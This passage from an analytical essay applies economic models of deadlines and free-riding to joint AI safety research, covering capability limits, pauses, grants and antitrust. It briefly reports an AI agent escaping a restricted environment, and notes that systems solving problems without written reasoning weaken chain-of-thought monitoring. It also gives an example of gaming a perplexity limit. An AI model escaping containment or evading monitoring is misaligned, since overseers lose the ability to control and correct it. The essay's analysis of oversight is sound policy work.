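where pᵢ is the probability that the system gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A lower number means better predictions.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed common limits on this measure and others. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until people had a better way to monitor AI systems, such as a successor to reading their chains of thought. The proposal therefore sets a milestone rather than a date. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he writes that he is eager to work on shared measures but that a limit based on this one would have several drawbacks.

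The two companies do not yet have a common measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's systems split words into more tokens, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two systems predict words equally well, each with a total of 1.2 per word. A system that uses 1.5 tokens per word then scores 0.8 per token, and one that uses two scores 0.6. OpenAI also took its test text from its own code, which its competitors presumably do not have.

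A developer could also get around such a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable AI system that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit, while remaining almost as useful.

### Whether rivals can see each other's effort

Developers know little about how hard their competitors work on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the outside world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and Kaplan writes that these companies rarely share data like the new curves.

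A lab can keep much hidden from competitors even when it publishes its loss curves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.02 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that. OpenAI published the figures nine months after the change. The figures also measure only capability, so competitors still cannot tell from them how many people or how much computing power OpenAI devotes to safety.

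This supports the models with hidden effort, including Bonatti and Hörner's and Campbell and colleagues'. But some effort may become easier to see. Anthropic has published figures on how it allocates computing power, and it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If several developers did the same, and counted safety research separately, each could see roughly what the others were contributing.

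Bonatti and Hörner's argument gives no reason to expect more work as a result. But Brütt's students worked at least as hard when their partners could see them, perhaps to set an example. Kaplan, replying twelve days after Pachocki's post, says he is responding in kind. This looks like the same behaviour, although it concerns openness rather than effort.

Seeing each other's choices should help developers more when they are looking for faults. If a new AI system passes a safety test, the result can't reassure other developers much unless they know how thorough the test was. This resembles Bonatti and Hörner's later model, in which the only possible news is bad and players do better if they can see each other's choices.

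### What developers publish and what they keep

OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found in each other's systems, and the Forum publishes its reports on its website. This work is closer to the version of Campbell and colleagues' model in which successes are public, and in that version a deadline doesn't help the partners.

The Forum's members keep other results from the public but share them with each other. In June 2026, Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a US congressional committee about its private channel for sharing vulnerabilities and intelligence on threats. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that experts review material on hacking before publication because it could create security risks. Because the members still share the information, this secrecy doesn't make anyone work harder, unlike the silence in Campbell and colleagues' model.

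A developer might also keep a useful safety method secret. Outsiders cannot count such cases, but developers have a commercial reason to stay quiet. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's figures took some thought because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In Campbell and colleagues' model, partners stay quiet to keep each other working and pool everything at the deadline, but a developer that hides a method to protect its lead may not plan to share it at all.

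Developers may also hide their failures. Campbell and colleagues mention work by Akcigit and Liu (2011) in which firms don't disclose failed research. This delays innovation because competitors keep trying an approach that one firm already knows is a dead end. A deadline for results would do little about this, since a company with only a failed approach could report nothing.

### Whether a solution exists

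Partners in a narrow task usually know that they can finish it. OpenAI and Anthropic could be confident of completing their tests, and the Forum's members know that they can write a report. Both groups also know roughly how much work is involved, so these tasks resemble Georgiadis's model, where a deadline that holds can be quite useful.

Nobody knows whether people can keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Kaplan refers to uncertainties about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) describes alignment as a problem the company hopes to work on with an automated AI researcher. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports a later statement in which OpenAI's leaders added that even a perfectly aligned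 system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

Bonatti and Hörner's starting assumption fits this larger problem best, and in their model a deadline helps only a little. Campbell and colleagues' argument for deadlines is much weaker when partners have such doubts.

Even Bonatti and Hörner assume more knowledge than AI developers have. The partners in their model know how quickly a feasible project would succeed, so they can calculate how far to lower their estimate that the project is feasible after each month without success. Nobody knows this rate for alignment, so two years without a solution might mean that none exists or only that finding one takes ten years. Külpmann's model allows for this kind of uncertainty, but his advice depends on whether past work makes the next step more likely to succeed, which is hard to judge in alignment research.

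Even a developer with no partners might put off some safety work if automated researchers will soon make that work much cheaper. A deadline would then discourage sensible waiting as well as free-riding. The case for waiting is weaker if the work has to be ready before the same automated researchers make AI systems much more capable.

### One breakthrough or many small results

Most joint safety work so far consists of many partial results. The 11 grants from the AI Safety Fund cover subjects as different as biological threats, hacking and the supervision of AI agents, and success in one would not end work on the rest. In OpenAI's tests, no AI system was best at everything, so there was no single fault to correct.

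This favours models in which each success adds value without ending the project, such as those of Campbell and colleagues and Rahmani and colleagues. How much a deadline helps then depends on the value of a further success. A second team that looks for the same fault in the same system may add little. But OpenAI writes that some of Anthropic's tests covered more specialised subjects, such as whistleblowing, and helped to check its own systems in less conventional situations. A second result of that kind is valuable, which is what makes a deadline useful in Campbell and colleagues' model.

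Some results also make later ones easier. OpenAI concluded that more standardised software for running tests would simplify future exchanges. A developer that builds such software has no reason to hide it from its partners, since it will help them get more done. Campbell and colleagues' argument that partners will hide their successes therefore does not apply to such software, and neither does Bonatti and Hörner's assumption that early work can only discourage partners.

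Pachocki's milestone is more like a single breakthrough. If someone found a reliable successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, every developer could go beyond the first limit. Each would want that successor but might hope that another developer would pay for the research.

### Whether each company gains alike

Partners in the models usually receive equal prizes. Developers do not gain equally from safety research, partly because the company that does the work often gets to use the result first and may earn a better reputation. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures and quotes a reader who praised the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

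Even a modest private reward can remove most of the reason to wait. Suppose that, in the running example for Bonatti and Hörner's model, whoever makes the breakthrough gets a bonus b on top of the shared prize v. A partner who waits now risks losing the bonus, and the condition that sets each partner's effort u becomes

pλu(c − λb) = r[pλ(v + b) − c].

With no bonus, the partners start at an effort of 0.3. A bonus of 10 per cent of the prize raises their starting effort to 0.7, and with a bonus of about 13 per cent they work full time from the first day. Bonuses of this size would leave little waiting for a deadline to prevent.

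A shared breakthrough is also worth less to the company that makes it if it helps a competitor catch up. If this reduces the prize from 1 to 0.6 for both partners, and there is no bonus, their initial effort falls from 0.3 to 0.1. They also stop finding work worthwhile once their belief that the project can succeed drops to a third, instead of a fifth.

Limits on AI development raise the stakes further, because the most cautious company may lose the most. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable systems in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company argues for shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. In the partnership models, partners can lose the effort they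 put in, but none of the models includes the loss of a partner's market position.

### Rivals who could help each other

Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2025), in *Fostering collaboration*, study two agents with opposing interests. Each has his own project, and a principal, who might be an employer or a standards body, has to choose one of the two by a deadline. At every moment, each agent divides a fixed amount of effort between his own project and his rival's. If he keeps a share a for his own and the rival keeps a share a′ for theirs, the state X of the agent's project changes by

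dX = [β + μ(a + 1 − a′)]dt + σdB.

Here μ is the progress per unit of effort, β is how the project would drift without any work, and σdB is luck, good or bad. Everyone sees how the projects are doing, but the principal cannot reward or punish the agents for how they divide their effort. The principal wants the chosen project to be as good as possible, while each agent cares only about being chosen.

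If the principal picks the better project on the last day, the agents never help each other, and half their work goes into a project nobody will use. If the principal chooses on the first day, the loser gives up nothing by helping the winner, but the choice may turn out to be wrong. Deb and colleagues prove that the best rule is to choose the first project to take a large enough lead. The required lead shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches. The agents compete until one project reaches that lead, and then both work on it.

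Suppose each agent's work adds one unit a year to whichever project it goes into, and luck typically moves each project by one unit over a year (β = 0, μ = σ = 1). The table gives the expected value of the chosen project at the deadline.

| Deadline | Choose the better project on the last day | Choose at random on the first day | Choose the first to take a large enough lead | If the agents did whatever the principal wanted |
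|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 2 years | 2.80 | 4.00 | 4.12 | 4.25 |

With a one-year deadline, the required lead starts at about half a unit, and one project reaches it after six or seven weeks on average. The best rule improves on last-day choice by about a sixth when the deadline is three months away and by almost half when it is two years away. A short deadline leaves rivals little time to benefit from working together.

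Developing a common measure of AI capability plausibly fits these models. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own figures, and each would probably prefer a standard that suits its own systems. A standards body could let the two companies develop competing measures, and it could adopt the first that was clearly better. Both companies could then improve that measure.

That would work only if the companies believed the choice was final. In the model, a principal who cannot commit to a rule ends up choosing on the last day, and the agents never collaborate. The Frontier Model Forum might find it hard to commit, because its members are the rivals it would have to choose between.

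Deb and colleagues also assume that participants give up nothing by making an effort, so their model contains no free-riding. A real company whose measure had lost would have other uses for its staff. It might still help if it benefited from a good standard, but then it could also free-ride by waiting for the winner to do the work.

### People outside the partnership

The joint optimum in these models is based only on the partners' payoffs. If an AI system causes serious harm, it will affect many people who had no part in developing it, so the partners' best plan may stop the search too early.

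Suppose that, in the running example, a breakthrough is also worth 8 to outsiders, four times its value to the two partners together. The search is then worth continuing until the belief that the project is feasible falls to 0.02, which takes 3.9 person-years of work instead of the 2.2 in the joint optimum. If the project is feasible, the extra work raises the chance of success from 89 to 98 per cent. With the deadline that suits the partners best, the chance is only 68 per cent.

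Outsiders may also lose if developers keep a result to themselves, even when secrecy benefits the developers. But publishing a new jailbreak before anyone has fixed the weakness could help attackers, so secrecy sometimes protects the public too.

One way to deal with both problems is to report confidentially to a public authority. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that information sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes, and that confusing them could produce rules too narrow for meaningful oversight. Companies may warn each other about a weakness without telling anyone who could order them to fix it.

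### Why rivals may be unable to set a date

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers may then pay more or get less. Two AI developers that agree to finish a set of safety tests by June are unlikely to break this rule, but they might break it if they agree that neither will train a more capable system before then.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Leaders who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily agreed on anything, so the subscribers will probably need further evidence. But even a weak case is expensive to fight, and it gives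 company lawyers a reason to advise against any common date.

Developers can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a measure that companies could use individually, each adopting the common limits for itself. But a company that adopts a limit on its own can also drop it on its own, which makes the limit a weaker commitment device. Constantin points out that OpenAI's later statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one did not.

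Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards and said that pacing AI development does not mean stopping innovation.

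Experience so far supports Altman's position on joint research and information sharing. The Forum's members share vulnerabilities under rules that the Forum says ensure compliance with antitrust law, and OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their joint exercise a year before Amodei's request. But neither arrangement required a company to delay a product, so neither is evidence that developers could safely agree to a slowdown.

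The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption broad enough to cover agreements on release dates could also protect companies that had commercial reasons to avoid competing. Guidance carries less of that risk and would tell developers what they can discuss, but it would not stop customers from suing.

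Developers would face less legal risk if a government set the deadline by law, because they could comply without making an agreement among themselves.

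## Whether outside deadlines would speed or distort joint AI safety research

A funder can set a deadline for the researchers it pays without asking rivals to agree on one. The effect of a government's or funder's deadline on research depends mostly on what happens when it passes. Researchers lose their funding when a grant runs out, and a company that misses a regulator's deadline may have to pay a fine or leave a market. When a temporary pause in AI development ends, developers resume work on more capable systems, whether or not anyone has found a way to make them safe.

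### When the money stops

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with a coalition of other governments, charities and companies. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Some of the money comes from AI developers. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that OpenAI gave £5.6 million and that Anthropic and Microsoft also belong to the coalition.

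UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. The institute pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and researchers typically also have a monthly call with an adviser. If they don't finish within the agreed time, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back, unless there are good reasons for the failure. The non-profit Foresight Institute is more flexible about length. Its *Secure AI Grant* covers short and multi-year projects, and the institute may pay for longer ones in stages that depend on progress.

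Funding can reduce waiting even without a deadline. In the running example, if a funder paid half the cost of the partners' effort, each would start at an effort of 0.8 instead of 0.3. If it paid about 58 per cent, they would start full time. The Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, including salaries for hours supported by an audit trail, so the researchers it funds gain little by leaving the work to a partner.

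When researchers bear none of the cost, the end date mainly protects the funder. They have no reason to stop when a project looks hopeless, so someone else has to decide when to stop paying. Like the employer in Moroni's model, that person may stop too early.

A short grant can also change what a team proposes. The earlier example compared a quick approach that needs one breakthrough with an ambitious one that needs two. If two partners work full time for six months, the ambitious result has to be worth about 2.4 times as much as the quick one to justify the risk. With 24 months, it has to be worth only 8 per cent more. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes five tests that applications must pass. One requires more than incremental improvements, but another requires goals that the team can realistically reach in the time proposed, so an original idea that would take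 too long fails.

Short grants also favour teams that already have staff. One applicant complained that having to start within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit. UK AISI replied that a plan could include time for recruitment. Even so, a team with researchers in place will get more done in six months.

It is hard to tell whether these terms have made research safer or shallower. The funded projects include mathematics, learning theory and a study by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris of how rules and information could help control AI systems. None of these appears aimed at quick results. But UK AISI chose them from more than 800 applications, and outsiders cannot know what the applicants would have proposed if they had had five years to do the work.

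UK AISI announced that applications for the next grant round would open in the summer, but it now describes the programme as closed and a similar one in 2026 as unlikely. Teams that hoped to continue with a second grant may have a firmer end date than they expected.

### When a penalty follows

A regulator can also penalise failure. Suppose that, in the running example, each partner must pay a fine as large as the prize if the pair has no breakthrough by the deadline, when the search ends. A success on the last day is then worth twice as much, because it wins the prize and avoids the fine. The full-effort deadline lengthens from about seven months to just over eleven, and the chance of a breakthrough rises from 34 to 42 per cent, close to the 44 per cent of the joint optimum.

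Half of these projects are impossible. The partners would pay the fine 58 per cent of the time, and each would expect to lose 0.24 instead of gaining 0.24. They would rather not take part, or would press for a later date. Fines suit tasks that people know they can finish, such as running a test or writing a report.

The Seoul commitment was a task of this kind. At a summit there in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if it could not stay below that level. The promise was voluntary, so a company that missed the date risked only its reputation.

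Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they promised to, so the deadline cannot explain theirs. Most of the other companies that published did so close to the deadline. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in the first days of February 2025, the last of them as the Paris summit opened. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with such policies in March. Eight of the twenty signatories, including France's Mistral AI, were not among them.

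The rush before the summit suggests that the deadline led some companies to publish their frameworks sooner. It is weaker evidence about how deadlines affect free-riding, because each company had to write its own framework and could not leave the job to a rival. Companies that waited still had an advantage, since they could read what Anthropic and OpenAI had written.

Some of the frameworks had little substance. xAI published a draft that applied only to future systems and promised a revised version within three months, but did not release it until August. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Haste cannot fully explain the low scores, because companies that had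 started well before the deadline also scored 35 per cent or less. A publication deadline gives companies a reason to publish a framework, but much less reason to make it demanding.

A law could set out what a framework must contain, but only if somebody knows how to meet its requirements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the most important requirements of a proposed US federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist and will take years to build. The European Union postponed dates in its AI Act partly because standards were not finished. A regulator could start with a deadline for developing the methods, but that would be joint research of unknown difficulty, for which fines work badly.

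### When capability work resumes

In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked labs and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer paused.

The six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. By then, four developers had founded the Frontier Model Forum, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Anthropic had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September. So some safety protocols appeared within the letter's timetable without a pause. But most were individual companies' own protocols, while the signatories had wanted shared rules with outside auditors.

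Even if the labs had paused, a fixed period might have given them little reason to hurry. In the running example, extending the best deadline to a year would add nine percentage points to the chance of success if the partners worked full time all year, but it adds only one because they slow down. A pause that postpones the date by which safety research has to succeed could lose most of its value for the same reason. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers would have to use the extra time wisely.

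Developers would have more reason to work on safety research if a pause ended only when they had met a condition. If one breakthrough released everyone, each developer would still be tempted to let a rival find it, but if each had to show that its own systems were safe, a slow developer would lose time in the market. Developers would then also have a reason to declare success on thin evidence, so someone else would have to judge whether they had met the condition. According to the newspaper Dawn, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a meaningful pause would require agreement between several well-resourced labs, and rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it.

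In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause and instead proposes requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable system before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long this would delay AI that could fully automate AI research and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how long it would delay superintelligence.

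| Length of the wait | Delay to automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both estimates come from forecasting models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are less independent than they look. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because developers carry on with their previous system, which is only slightly worse. They contrast this delay with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland supports the wait but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly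 inadequate.

The kind of research delayed matters as well as the length of the delay. Anthropic's promise rules out only research aimed at improving capabilities, so safety researchers could use the new system at once. For two weeks, or three months under the longer proposal, they would not have to compete with capability researchers for it. That makes safety work easier, which is a better remedy for waiting than extra time, but the proposal doesn't require developers to use this period for safety work.

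The details of a waiting rule could also distort how developers test. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a minimum period of testing before any internal use, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The post advises against also blocking further training during the wait, because developers would then submit fewer versions of each system for testing. It also warns that some problems in more capable systems take longer to surface, so a period that is long enough now may be too short later.

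ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its latest system in November 2026. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay is for six weeks, but that Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This gives the company's safety staff a goal to meet by January, but the company wants to resume training and also decides whether they have met it. Lifland estimates that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

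### Dates that developers set for themselves

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

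The partners in the running example work part time for the first 21 months even with a two-year deadline, so a deadline four years away would have done little to speed them up. But the team did not last long enough to test this. The episode is better evidence that a deadline does little if the organisation that sets it can move the resources elsewhere.

Anthropic has since tried shorter dates. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) publishes goals with target dates, hoping that a public date will make many departments coordinate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records what became of the earlier ones:

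| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Staff finished it on 29 March |
| First study of running research on isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September and then met most of the goal |
| Prototype for checking which AI system produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Staff built it on time |
| Measures to keep training in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, partly achieved |
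| Automated search for jailbreaks that outperforms outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Staff finished it on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic judged all of these outcomes itself, but they are still informative. Staff finished the clearly defined tasks on time or early. They met the revised deadline for isolated networks partly by leaving out physical security. Anthropic retired the most open-ended goal, which concerned alignment, without replacing it, and says it wants to think more about which alignment goals are effective. It did keep a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of using a system trained on a new version.

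Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are public goals rather than commitments. That makes them weak as commitment devices, but it also let Anthropic postpone the network study in May, when the company thought the same people could do more good on another security project.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI systems, has shortened its research horizon without setting a deadline. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes an earlier, similar shift by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious to pragmatic work.

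Lindsey gives two reasons for this shift, though critics of deadlines might see it as the move to shallow questions that they predict. AI systems increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so what they do write is less useful for monitoring, and recent incidents have created a need for people who can find out why a system misbehaved. The problem has become more urgent, and researchers who expect little time are right to choose work that can produce results soon, like the researcher in Carnehl and Schneider's model who has less than a year left. The team also continues some basic science. But if several leading teams reason this way at once, each may be relying on the others to do the long-term work. That would be free-riding on exploration, and a shorter deadline would make it worse.

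### The case for speed

Supporters of deadlines can point out that developers respond to them. Several companies published their safety frameworks just in time for the Paris AI summit, and Anthropic met most of its well-defined goals.

Speed may also matter more in AI safety than in most research, because a safety method is of little use if it arrives after the dangerous system. Suppose that, in the running example, there is a 50 per cent chance each year that such a system arrives and makes the search pointless, and that only outsiders take this into account. The full-effort deadline then makes the prospect of a breakthrough worth about 50 per cent more to outsiders, compared with only about 1 per cent more to the partners.

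But partners who took the danger seriously would not need a deadline. The risk of being too late has the same effect as impatience, and at this level it would make both work full time from the first day. An outside deadline is therefore most useful when developers worry less about time than the public does. Showing that people finish things by a date is also easier than showing that they would otherwise have waited for one another. Anthropic's departments may have needed a date because they had other priorities, and the companies in Seoul each had a separate document to write.

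### The case for distortion

Deadlines also favour work that people can define in advance. After October, Anthropic's dated goals covered security, misuse, policy and monitoring of its own development work, but not alignment. The Seoul deadline produced documents, which are easy to count, but some contained only weak commitments. If funders and regulators relied mainly on dates, developers could meet every deadline and still make little progress on the most important problem.

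Those who set deadlines can reply that a good standard, fixed beforehand, prevents much of this distortion. In February, Anthropic decided that its automated search for jailbreaks would have to match or exceed the findings of all its outside testers. According to Anthropic, the search matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, so the company met its date early without lowering the standard.

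This reply is convincing for tasks with a clear test. For alignment, researchers don't yet agree on which test would be sufficient, and choosing one too soon could lead everyone to work towards passing it. The distortion is then harder to avoid and for an outsider to notice.

### A need that outlasts the date

A deadline makes partners work by threatening to end a project that may still be worthwhile. In the usual models, partners who miss the deadline lose only a prize. If the project is a search for a way to keep AI under control, people still need the answer after the deadline passes.

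Stopping at a deadline can mean losing a large expected benefit. In the running example, when the partners reach their best deadline, they still give the project a 24 per cent chance of being feasible. If a breakthrough is worth 8 to outsiders, another unit of work brings an expected benefit of 2.4 at a cost of 0.2. Sixteen more months of full-time work would produce a breakthrough in 23 per cent of the cases where the partners had stopped. A funder who cares about safety should therefore want to extend the deadline, and researchers who realise this will expect an extension.

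Handing the search to a new team doesn't solve the problem. The original partners would lose little by failing if the new team worked full time until it succeeded and its success benefited them as much as their own. At the start, a unit of work would improve a partner's position by only 0.05, a quarter of its cost, so the partners would do nothing and wait for the new team.

A funder that wants a deadline to put pressure on a team without ending the research has to take away something that belongs only to the team, such as its grant or its claim to a bonus. A regulator can similarly stop a company from releasing a system until it meets a safety requirement. The company then loses money until it complies, so it still has a reason to do the work after the deadline passes.

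If a pause has a fixed end, the time set aside for safety research runs out just as developers return to building more dangerous systems and the need for that research grows. This is a good reason to make the end of a pause depend on progress in that research, even though such progress is hard to judge.

### What research agents change

AI agents that can do research may make much shorter deadlines practical. Anthropic reports that its automated search for jailbreaks took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for human testers. It also thinks AI could fully automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 the company told US regulators it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress, though it based this on what it expects from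 future systems.

How far the useful deadline shrinks depends on whether agents make research cheaper as well as faster. Suppose agents let each partner in the running example do ten times as much research in a year, at the same cost per unit. The full-effort deadline falls from about seven months to three weeks. Without a deadline, the partners would not use the extra capacity. They would start at the same pace as before, now only 3 per cent of what they could do, because the incentive to wait has not changed.

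If agents also cut the cost of each unit of research to a tenth, the full-effort deadline is about nine and a half weeks. Research is worth continuing for longer when it costs less, which offsets part of the gain in speed. The partners also need a deadline less, because they would start at sixteen times their old pace without one.

A 24-month deadline set with human researchers in mind may leave far more slack than intended if AI agents do much of the work. But people still have to check the results, and some faults appear only after a system has run for a long time. If a project needs two months of human review, a three-week deadline would encourage the partners to skip it. Funders could instead set a short deadline for the automated work and a separate period for checking it.

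Rapid change also makes it risky to set a deadline far ahead. Someone who sets a two-year deadline now has to guess how productive agents will be by then. Overestimating their productivity could cut off worthwhile research, and underestimating it could let the partners wait.

### One end date or regular reviews

Regular reviews let a funder correct such guesses. They also suit a need with no end date, because the funder can change the team or the approach and keep the search going.

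A review, like a request to extend a deadline, puts pressure on partners only if there is a real chance of refusal. The UK AISI terms allow refusal, since payments depend on monthly reports and the funders can end a failing grant. Whether researchers take this seriously will depend on how often the funders refuse.

The studies of American grants suggest that judging results often would push researchers towards projects with little risk of failure, so reviewers could instead pay partners for the work they have done.

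In the running example, if reviewers could reliably verify effort, the partners could work full time for as long as the search was worthwhile for everyone, including outsiders. That would be about 23 months, just within the longest grants the Alignment Project recommends. The chance of a breakthrough would be 49 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under the best single deadline.

In practice, reviewers have trouble verifying effort. Timesheets record attendance but not how hard people worked, and monthly reports take time away from research. Verification might be easier when AI agents do the work, because a funder could inspect records of what they did and how much computing power they used. Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, with AI systems to analyse them. These records are mainly meant to detect theft and sabotage, but similar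 ones could show a funder how much work each partner in a joint project had contributed.
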